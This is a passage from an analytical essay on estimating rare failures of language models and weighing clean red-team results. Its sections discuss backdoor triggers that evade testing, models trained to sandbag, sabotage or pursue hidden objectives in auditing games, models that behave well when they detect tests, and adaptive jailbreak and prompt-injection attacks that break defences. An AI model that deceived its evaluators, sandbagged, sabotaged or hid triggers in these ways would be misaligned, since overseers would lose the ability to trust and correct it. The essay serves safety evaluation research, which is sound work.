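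Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling produces a bad reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one reply per prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely reply to each. When 10,000 replies to each request were sampled at random, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them.

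To avoid drawing 10,000 replies per prompt, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity so that it complied more often, sampled from this unsafe version and reweighted the results. They matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The unsafe version must be able to write every harmful reply the original could, and they ensured this by mixing the two models. It must also write each important kind of harmful reply often enough to appear in a sample, which mixing doesn't guarantee.

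An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the failure rate on another. For one request, Angell and colleagues put the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 at $5 \times 10^{-12}$. The worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised it to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$, about 300 million times higher. They could still forecast the highest risk in a large set of paraphrases from a random 30 per cent of them. Nearly every request had paraphrases in both the sample and the remainder, so this shows that the forecast works for new wordings of the same requests, but leaves open whether it works for new requests.

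### When the unsafe model fails differently

A developer who has trained a model to be safer can create an unsafe version by reversing the training. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a model with a less safe variant and estimated the original model's rate of harmful behaviour from the trend across the blends. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed this into a method that needs only one batch of labelled replies.

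ALE compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each token before and after safety training, then pushes them past the original model in the unsafe direction:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}) - \log Z_\alpha,$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\alpha = -1$ this is the safer model, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the original. In the main example, Qwen3-8B had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison took. At $\alpha = 4.5$, it wrote insecure code in 124 of 1,024 replies.

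The researchers calculated how fast the probability of each sampled failure changed with $\alpha$. This gave them the slope of a line for the logarithm of the failure rate, and they extended that line back to the safer model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Direct sampling at these rates can take hundreds of thousands of replies. The method assumes that the line stays straight over the whole distance, and they tested it only on short pieces of code from one model, with fixed prompts.

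Reichherzer and colleagues also made an importance sampling estimate from the same replies. This estimate doesn't need a straight line, but it can only count failures that the unsafe model writes. To check this, they measured coverage, which here means the share of the safer model's known failures that also appeared among the unsafe model's failures. The table gives five of their harder cases. An estimate that agreed exactly with direct sampling would score 1.

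| Failures per 100,000, by direct sampling | Coverage | Line estimate ÷ direct rate | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first case, reweighting made failures look about 77 times rarer than they were. The estimate looked precise, because the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the estimated failure rate to the actual rate ran from 0.008 to 0.02. The unsafe model had written plenty of insecure programs, but they were different from the ones the safer model wrote. In the third case, both estimates were far too low. An auditor would have no warning of this, because measuring coverage requires a collection of the safer model's real failures, and anyone who had that collection could count them instead.

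### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Testers who have found many failures may want to know how many kinds they have missed. I. J. Good published a method for such problems in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose that a campaign has found 1,000 failures, and that 12 of them are the only one of their kind. The probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about

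$$\frac{12}{1{,}000} = 1.2\%.$$

To see why, we can compare each of the 1,000 failures with the other 999. A failure is of a new kind only if it has no match among the others, and 12 of the 1,000 have no match.

The estimate can be quite uncertain. By a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates, the error for $N$ independent observations is at most

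$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$. With 1,000 failures and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 16 percentage points. The guarantee covers the worst case and the usual error is smaller, but getting the guaranteed error down to one point would take about 257,000 failures.

The observations also have to be independent. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* suggests that Good–Turing estimates for word sequences are inaccurate because language is "clumpy", with words tending to recur close together. Red-teaming results are clumpy too, because a tester who finds a weakness will usually try variations on it. This adds failures of the same kind and makes new kinds seem less likely than they are.

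The estimate depends even more on what counts as a kind. If testers sort the 1,000 failures into fraud, malware and a few other large groups, probably none will be alone in its group, and the estimate will be zero. If they count every different wording as a separate kind, nearly every failure will be alone and the estimate will be close to 100 per cent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. As the number of kinds rose from 14 to 44 to 78, a larger share of the same data fell into kinds with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the data was in kinds with fewer than five examples.

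When a red-teaming campaign finds no failures, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Pal and colleagues avoid this by counting kinds of input instead of kinds of failure. If 300 of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations are each the only one of their kind, about 3 per cent of future conversations will be of kinds that the tests never included. Testers can calculate this useful measure of coverage even when they have found no failures, but it doesn't show whether the system fails on those future conversations.

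### A model that fails only on an exact trigger

A model might behave well unless a prompt contains one exact phrase, and then always fail. Someone may have planted the phrase, as in the backdoor experiments. A prompt containing nearly the whole phrase would have no unusual effect on the model's replies or internal activity. Even if only one test prompt in a billion contains the phrase, it could be much more common in real use, since anyone who knows it can type it.

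Jones and colleagues' method would fit its line to ten prompts without the trigger. If the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-40}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-36}$, the exponent shrinks by a tenth with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt in a billion is about $10^{-19}$. But a billion prompts have a 63 per cent chance of including the trigger, in which case the worst prompt's elicitation probability is 1. A good fit doesn't rule out this mistake, because the ten points might lie exactly on the line.

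RARETRAP would also seem to work at first, because replies differ in severity for reasons unrelated to the trigger. After eight levels and 7,300 queries, its 1,000 current prompts would represent the most severe ten-millionth of all prompts. If none of them failed, the rule of three would appear to bound the failure rate at

$$\frac{3}{1{,}000} \times 10^{-7} = 3 \times 10^{-10},$$

which is less than a third of the true rate.

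The multiplication is still valid here. Prompts with the trigger are among the most severe, so they make up one in 100 of that top ten-millionth. About ten of them would appear in 1,000 random draws from it. But RARETRAP can reach this group only through small changes to earlier prompts, and no series of increasingly severe prompts leads to the trigger. Its 7,300 queries therefore provide no more evidence than about 7,300 random tests, which bound the failure rate at one in 2,400.

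Importance sampling over prompts gives an estimate of zero unless the search finds the trigger. The methods of Angell and Reichherzer and their colleagues might give the right answer for every prompt the tester chose, but the tester might never choose one with the trigger. Recombining records of internal activity doesn't help, since ordinary prompts produce none of the activity that leads to the failure. Testing also produces no failures for a Good–Turing estimate to use. Counting kinds of input could even be falsely reassuring, because an email containing the trigger phrase might belong to a kind that the testers had tried thousands of times.

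This changes if part of the trigger has part of the effect. A random ten-word prompt matches the ten-word trigger from the earlier example once in $10^{40}$ tries. If every step towards the phrase made the reply slightly more severe, RARETRAP could in principle reach it in 40 levels, with 36,100 queries. The steps would have to be small, so near-synonyms of the trigger's words would need to have some effect too. If only the exact words had any effect, about one random prompt in 1,000 would have a correct word in the right place, which is too few to make up the top tenth. A fitted line could also work if the test set included some partial triggers and the full trigger continued the same trend.

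Ordinary refusals often do give partial signs. The requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused at first but answered within 10,000 tries had a measurable chance of failure all along. A model that deliberately hides its behaviour might give signs too, if it sometimes mistakes a test for real use. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that even very rare mistakes of this kind would make such a model fail more often than a harmless one. Even a rough estimate could reveal the difference, because a harmless model would almost never take a complicated catastrophic action by accident.

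A tester could estimate the probability of a failure from the model's internal activations, even if its replies gave no sign of it. The Alignment Research Center describes a catastrophe that happens only when 20 internal features are active together, where each feature is active on one prompt in 100. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, each feature would be active about ten times. If the features are independent, the tester can calculate the probability of all 20 being active together as $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, without seeing the catastrophe. If the features tend to occur together, the true probability would be much higher. When the centre published this idea in 2024, the approach had not yet done better than importance sampling in its experiments.

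In the best case, a tester would understand the mechanism well enough to need no near-failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone who knows what the function does can estimate the probability of that output as one in $2^{256}$. Similarly, a tester who could find the part of a model that checks for a trigger might be able to work out how often it would respond without knowing the trigger.

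## What it means when a determined search finds nothing

Someone determined to make a model fail tries a prompt, studies the reply and adjusts the next prompt. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because each attempt depends on the last and the attempts don't come from any stated distribution. A thousand unsuccessful attempts by an expert therefore put no bound on the model's failure rate.

An expert's failed attempts to break a model may be better evidence of safety than a thousand random prompts that also fail. A model that survives is probably safe if the expert breaks nearly every unsafe model, but its survival is weak evidence if the expert rarely breaks any model.

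### How often the search works on unsafe and safe systems

Kaur turns this into a calculation. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a search procedure draws harmful behaviour out of an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so with a safe one. A safe system here is one whose risk is acceptable, which doesn't mean that it has no failing inputs, so $q_0$ can be well above zero. If $n$ independent searches all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

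$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

This is the formula for a clean benchmark, but it uses the success rates of a search instead of failure rates per prompt. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, and each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

Suppose that $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1. The search then finds nothing 10 per cent of the time if the system is unsafe and 90 per cent of the time if it is safe. A single clean search is therefore nine times as likely if the system is safe, which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. If the unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence.

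Now suppose that $q_1$ is still 0.9 but $q_0$ is 0.85. The search still breaks unsafe systems just as often, but it breaks most safe ones too. One clean search favours safety by only 1.5 to 1. Five of them favour it by 7.6 to 1, or 2.92 bits, which is less than one search provided in the first example. If both rates were 0.9, a clean search would be no evidence at all. A reader therefore needs both rates to interpret a clean search, and a red team that reports only how often its attacks succeed has not provided them.

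In the second example, a safe system would survive all five searches only about one time in 13,000. A tester who saw this happen should wonder whether the search was as powerful as it was supposed to be. Kaur chose all these rates for illustration, and they don't describe any real procedure.

In both examples, $n$ counts whole campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, because all hundred may fail together if the approach doesn't suit this model. Counting the prompts as a hundred trials worth 3.17 bits each would put the odds in favour of safety at about $10^{95}$ to 1. Kaur thinks this is the mistake evaluators are most likely to make when they apply the formula in their own favour. For a second trial, they have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Even then, two teams that learned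 from the same published attacks may miss the same failures.

A low $q_1$ also limits how strongly a clean search can support safety. Even with no false alarms ($q_0 = 0$), one clean search favours safety by $1/(1-q_1)$ to 1. If a procedure catches half of all unsafe systems, a clean search can favour safety by at most 2 to 1, the ratio Shlegeris guessed for red-teaming.

### Clean searches that stronger attacks overturned

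Many searches for adversarial examples in image classifiers have found little because the searches were weak. Many developers proposed defences against adversarial examples, attacked them, and reported that the defended network still classified most images correctly. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) argued that evaluators should ask whether their test would find adversarial examples if there were any. The researchers then attacked several defences again with stronger searches.

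| Defence | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 75% | about 10% |
| Cleaning the image with a trained denoiser | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 47% |

The first four defences had hidden adversarial examples from one kind of search without removing them. The denoiser had won a competition in which more than 100 attackers tried to fool it. Those attackers had no access to the network and didn't know which defence it used, so the result may have been a fair measure of safety against people in their position, but it didn't measure safety against someone with full access.

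Adversarial training held up against the new search, which found adversarial examples that the old one had missed in only 0.2 per cent of images. Surviving a second, quite different search is better evidence of robustness than surviving a longer version of the first.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single year of a leading machine learning conference, all claimed to be robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven appeared robust because they disrupted gradient-based search, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. The two that held were both forms of adversarial training. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) stated that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect by other researchers.

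Some weak searches would have been easy to spot. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change an image without limit can fool any classifier, so a search that fails under those conditions isn't working properly. Testers can run this check on the system they are evaluating, because they know in advance that the failures exist. A directed search is also suspect if random guessing finds failures it missed.

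Developers of defences for language models have repeated the mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email. The developers had mostly tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated searches that took no account of how the defence worked, and most reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. For two, the success rate rose from as low as 1 per cent to above 95 per cent. An online competition with over 500 participants also produced successful attacks in every scenario, whereas the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

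These results happen to provide an estimate of $q_1$. The later attacks proved that all 12 systems were unsafe, though most of the original evaluations had found almost nothing. If that is typical, $q_1$ for such evaluations is below one half, so a clean result favours safety by less than 2 to 1.

Nasr and colleagues' study of 12 defences may not be typical. They chose which defences to attack, and researchers who try to break a defence and fail have less reason to publish. Most of the 12 were also research proposals that they tested one at a time, whereas a commercial model may have several layers of protection. And they assumed an attacker with large computing resources, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much computing it would take to break. But their study is a good reason to distrust any search that finds nothing if the attackers didn't adapt to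 the system.

### Searching models with planted flaws

A developer can estimate $q_1$ before anyone overturns a clean result. It gives its testers a positive control, a model known to contain a failure, and counts how often they find that failure. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but rarely report the testers' success rate, and that nobody can weigh a clean result without it.

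The best-known example is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19 to 99 per cent, so an audit by such a team that finds nothing could favour safety by as little as 1.2 to 1 or by more than 100 to 1.

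That estimate covers only $q_1$. To estimate $q_0$, the testers also have to examine safe models without knowing which ones are safe. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, using a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to judge the models. He judged all five correctly, and put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent.

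The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, some of which included explicit statements of intent to sabotage, but these were lost among thousands of others when it averaged its scores and wrote its summary. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. So $q_1$ depends on the whole procedure, including who reads the results, and a developer that measures $q_1$ with an expert reader can't assume the same rate when it relies on the summary.

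The UK AI Security Institute had much less success in a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that sandbag, or conceal their abilities in a test. A red team trained two models to underperform on certain tests and gave three benign ones distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators spent 160 person-hours on the five models and flagged all three benign models but only one of the two sandbaggers. In this small sample, $q_0$ was therefore higher than $q_1$, and a clean finding would have been evidence of danger.

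In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

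Both games used too few models to give reliable rates. Catching three saboteurs out of three shows with 95 per cent confidence only that $q_1$ is above 37 per cent, and clearing two benign models out of two shows only that $q_0$ is below 78 per cent. The rule of three applies to the controls as well, so a developer would have to try a procedure on about 60 unsafe models, and catch every one, to show that it misses fewer than one in 20.

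Sheshadri and colleagues built enough models to make such estimates possible. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in four ways, producing 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It identified the planted behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58 per cent of the time with the best set of tools.

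The training method mattered about as much. Averaged over the sets of tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Tools that helped with the easy models often made the investigator worse at the hard ones. A developer could therefore test its procedure on easy models, measure a high $q_1$, and badly overestimate how well the procedure works on other models.

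These success rates are not direct estimates of $q_1$, because the investigator always had to name ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any one of them was right. It could never return a clean result, and there were no benign models on which it could raise a false alarm, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to report. If the rates were values of $q_1$, a clean audit with the best tools would favour safety by at most 2.4 to 1, and an average one on the hardest models by at most 1.3 to 1. A more capable investigator would probably find more.

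### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A measured $q_1$ applies to a new model only if testers would find that model's flaws about as easily as they found the planted ones. The new model's flaws might be easier or harder to find, and there are reasons to expect either.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that emerge from ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, while a flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to hide, and some of the saboteurs also sabotaged programming tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice the sabotage.

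Models deliberately trained to sandbag may also be harder to detect than models that learn to do it by accident. Taylor and colleagues let the red team design its models specifically to defeat the investigators. These models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it in their written thoughts, whereas a model that learned to sandbag by accident might reason about it openly there. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues suspect that retraining restores the abilities of models like theirs more easily than it would those of a model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goals.

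Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours and also found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4. So a procedure that works on planted flaws can find at least some natural ones. But the number of natural flaws the agent missed is unknown, so nobody can calculate its success rate on them.

Outside reviewers can sometimes show that a search missed something. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. METR pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more of the same kind. This doesn't mean that the assessment would miss severe misbehaviour, but testing it only on planted saboteurs would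 not have revealed that it missed the mild kind.

Developers could build more realistic controls from flaws discovered after a model's release. For example, Anthropic could give new testers the original version of Claude Fable 5's safeguards and measure how often they find the bypass that the Amazon researchers found. The testers would have to be unaware of the earlier discovery. These controls would still be biased towards flaws that somebody was able to find, and they wouldn't solve the problem of models that recognise tests. If the new model behaves well because it detects signs of a test and the control model doesn't, the measured $q_1$ will be too high.

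### What it would cost to find a failure

Without a good estimate of $q_1$, testers can still report how hard they searched and what a similar search would cost an attacker. FAR.AI did this for the four models on its July 2026 leaderboard (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team assembled a pool of more than 100 million possible attacks from known techniques and drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

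| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The two weaker models serve as positive controls for the other two. The same attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hundreds of times, so a toolkit that never works can't explain the clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But this shows only that the toolkit finds weaknesses like those of Grok and Gemini. A model with a different weakness might also have had clean results.

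The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three, which applies here because the 1,000 attacks were a random sample from a defined pool. With no successes in 1,000 attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million. At that rate, an attacker drawing at random would need several hundred tries on average to find one, and Timm and colleagues converted those tries into dollars.

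The figure therefore depends on how much FAR.AI searched as well as on how strong the models are. If the researchers had tested ten times as many attacks and again found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times higher, even with the same models. The figure is also an average, so at the highest rate of jailbreaks compatible with the result, an attacker who spent a tenth of the money would still have about a 10 per cent chance of success.

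The costs for the weaker models also depend on how they are calculated. The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak and tests it enough to be sure it is reliable. This came to between $102 and $581 in the areas where they found jailbreaks. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried. All these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

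Mistakes by the automated judge probably made the models look somewhat stronger than they were. When people checked 600 replies, the judge had missed 23.6 per cent of the successful attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would appear to work on about 69 per cent and would not count as universal. But missed attacks are unlikely to explain the clean results, because the check included 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies, and people found no successful attacks among them.

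A skilled attacker's costs would be very different. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8 per cent of the random ones. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. The researchers also deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, the kind Nasr and colleagues used to break defences with near-perfect records. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore calls the result "not a certificate of safety".

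The result does support the limited claim that, in July 2026, someone using this toolkit at random would probably have had to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the stronger models, if one existed. That might stop a curious teenager, but it is little money for a government or a well-funded terrorist group.

The claim also has to be re-established whenever the model or the available attacks change. Timm and colleagues had earlier used expert attacks to find ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3. They found none for biological threats in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas it had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Even if a model never changes, the cost of attacking it can drop suddenly. The first attacker may have to spend $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, but if they publish it, others can copy it for free until the developer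 blocks it.

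## How the architecture changes the inference

Testers can send inputs to any system and judge its outputs without knowing how it works. But if they find no failures, what they can conclude about the inputs they didn't try depends on how the system computes its outputs.

A system that takes a string of 20 bits as input has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. A tester draws 10,000 of them at random, and the system passes every test. For any system with this result, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03 per cent, so up to about 300 inputs could still cause failures.

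### The same clean result for five kinds of system

A lookup table stores a separate answer for every input. Since no entry affects any other, the tester learns only the sampled failure rate. In this example, the tester could check all million entries, but a table of every possible 100-word prompt would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

An ordinary program is easier to check, because people can read in its source code the conditions under which its behaviour changes. Suppose one line makes the program fail when all 20 bits of its input are 1. Ten thousand random tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of including that input, but anyone who reads the line can write a test that triggers the failure. Covering every branch still doesn't prove the program correct, because the inputs that follow a branch may not be homogeneous in Hamlet and Taylor's sense,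 meaning that some may fail while others pass.

A decision tree applies a series of simple checks, such as whether the seventh bit is 1, and gives a fixed answer at the end of each path. A tree that fails only when all 20 bits are 1 needs 21 paths, because a path can end at the first 0. The tester can read the paths from the tree and try one input for each. Those 21 tests cover all 1,048,576 inputs, as long as the right answer is the same for every input that follows a given path.

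A nearest-neighbour system stores examples and gives each new input the answer of the closest one. If the closest example with that answer is at distance $a$, and the closest with any other answer is at distance $b$, no change to the input smaller than $(b-a)/2$ can alter the output. A kernel method is a smoother relative that adds up contributions from all the stored examples $x_i$, each of which fades with distance:

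$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2w^2}\right).$$

The designer chooses the width $w$, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. Each bell curve has a maximum slope of about $0.61/w$, so the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is at most $0.61/w$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose $w$ is 4, the absolute weights add up to 1, and every test passes with a margin of 0.3. By the margin argument, each test covers every input within a distance of 1.98. Flipping up to three bits moves an input by at most $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, so each test covers 1,350 other inputs. After 10,000 random tests, an average of fewer than three of the million inputs would remain uncovered.

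So the same clean result can be consistent with 300 failures in a lookup table but almost none in a kernel method. It is harder to say how many failures a neural network could have. Its behaviour usually changes gradually, like a kernel method's, but this smoothness comes from training, and usually nobody knows a useful limit on how fast its output can change.

### What networks tend to learn

Mathematicians can describe a function as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies change slowly across the inputs and high frequencies change fast. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that networks learn the low frequencies first, a tendency called *spectral bias*. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that, for functions of one variable, training time grows with the square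 of the frequency. A pattern that oscillates ten times as fast therefore takes about a hundred times as long to learn, but a network that trains for long enough can still learn it.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, explained the order in which networks learn the components of a function by relating networks with very many parameters to a kernel method. The kernel determines how fast the network learns each component. It follows from the network's design, and the designer doesn't choose it for its smoothness.

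*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that random settings of a network's parameters, before any training, produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and that the same should be true of many kinds of network. This gives a tester some reason to extrapolate. Countless functions agree with 10,000 clean tests, but a network is more likely to have learned one that continues the pattern than one whose behaviour changes haphazardly on untested inputs.

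The strength of this reason depends on the network's components. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, computed their outputs on a grid of inputs and measured how complicated the resulting patterns were. Three common components made the patterns simpler: ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), residual connections (which let information skip a layer) and layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's values). Large weights, extra layers and the multiplication of internal values, as in attention, tended to make the patterns more complicated. The researchers also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, but its functions looked like white noise and it was practically useless.

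Developers are unlikely to abandon the bias toward simple functions entirely, but they may want to weaken it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed units that favour more complex functions. Networks with these units did better on several tasks, though not on images. A tester who assumed the usual amount of smoothness would overestimate how smooth such a network is.

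Smoothness can also vary within one network. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that changes that improved the accuracy of CIFAR-10 image classifiers tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near examples of each class. Tests on ordinary images could therefore make such a network look smoother than it is where an attacker might search.

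A simple function is not necessarily robust. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments on artificial data in which several features each predicted the right answer perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, which left them vulnerable to small changes in the input.

### Transformers and sensitive functions

For inputs made of separate symbols, the usual counterpart of smoothness is sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function $f$ at an input $x$ is the number of single bits whose flipping changes the output. Its average over all inputs of $n$ bits is

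$$s(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x \#\{i : f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i})\},$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ means $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. The most sensitive function is parity, which reports whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Every flip changes the answer, so parity on 20 bits has an average sensitivity of 20.

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers, the networks behind most language models, with LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time. They trained both on sets of 1,000 randomly labelled 40-bit strings. Both eventually fitted the labels perfectly, but the transformers learned much less sensitive functions. Transformers also did better at learning rules that depend on only a few bits. When 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong, they still learned these rules almost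 perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, found a reason for this difficulty in the geometry of the parameters. When a transformer computes parity on long inputs, almost any tiny change to its weights makes many of its answers wrong, so training has trouble finding such a solution. In one experiment, they trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten bits, labelled by a random rule. The transformers labelled the remaining strings by a less sensitive rule than the true one.

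That result supports the idea that a transformer treats untested inputs like their tested neighbours. But the transformers were wrong wherever the true rule's output changed and theirs didn't. Good behaviour can also depend on small differences in the input. A model should respond differently to a request for help reporting a stolen card and a request for help using one, but a model that is too smooth will treat them alike.

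Test results can hide the fact that a transformer has learned the wrong rule. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to learn rules from strings in which some bits had been flipped at random. For many rules, the transformers reached almost the best possible accuracy on new strings with the same kind of noise, but they had learned a simpler rule that gave wrong answers on strings without noise. A tester who used only noisy strings would have missed the error.

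The preference for simple rules also depends on the architecture. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, gave transformers and plain feedforward networks the same artificial tasks. The transformers coped better with noise but struggled to learn complex rules, while the feedforward networks kept improving on complex rules with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

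### A rare trigger is not a sensitive function

It is tempting to conclude that transformers are unlikely to contain hidden triggers, since a trigger makes a small change to the input matter a great deal. The arithmetic shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that the output is 1 for bad behaviour and 0 for good behaviour, and that a system behaves badly only when all 20 bits are 1. At that input, all 20 flips change the output. At each of the 20 inputs with a single 0, one flip does. At the other 1,048,555 inputs, no flip matters. The average sensitivity is

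$$\frac{20 + 20}{2^{20}} = \frac{20}{2^{19}} \approx 0.00004.$$

| When the output is 1 | Share of inputs | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The number of 1s is even (parity) | 50% | 20 |
| There are more 1s than 0s | 41% | 3.5 |
| The first bit is 1 | 50% | 1 |
| All 20 bits are 1 (trigger) | about 1 in a million | 0.00004 |
| Never | 0% | 0 |

The trigger has almost the same sensitivity as a system that never fails, so a bias towards low sensitivity makes the trigger hardly any less likely, though it makes parity much less likely.

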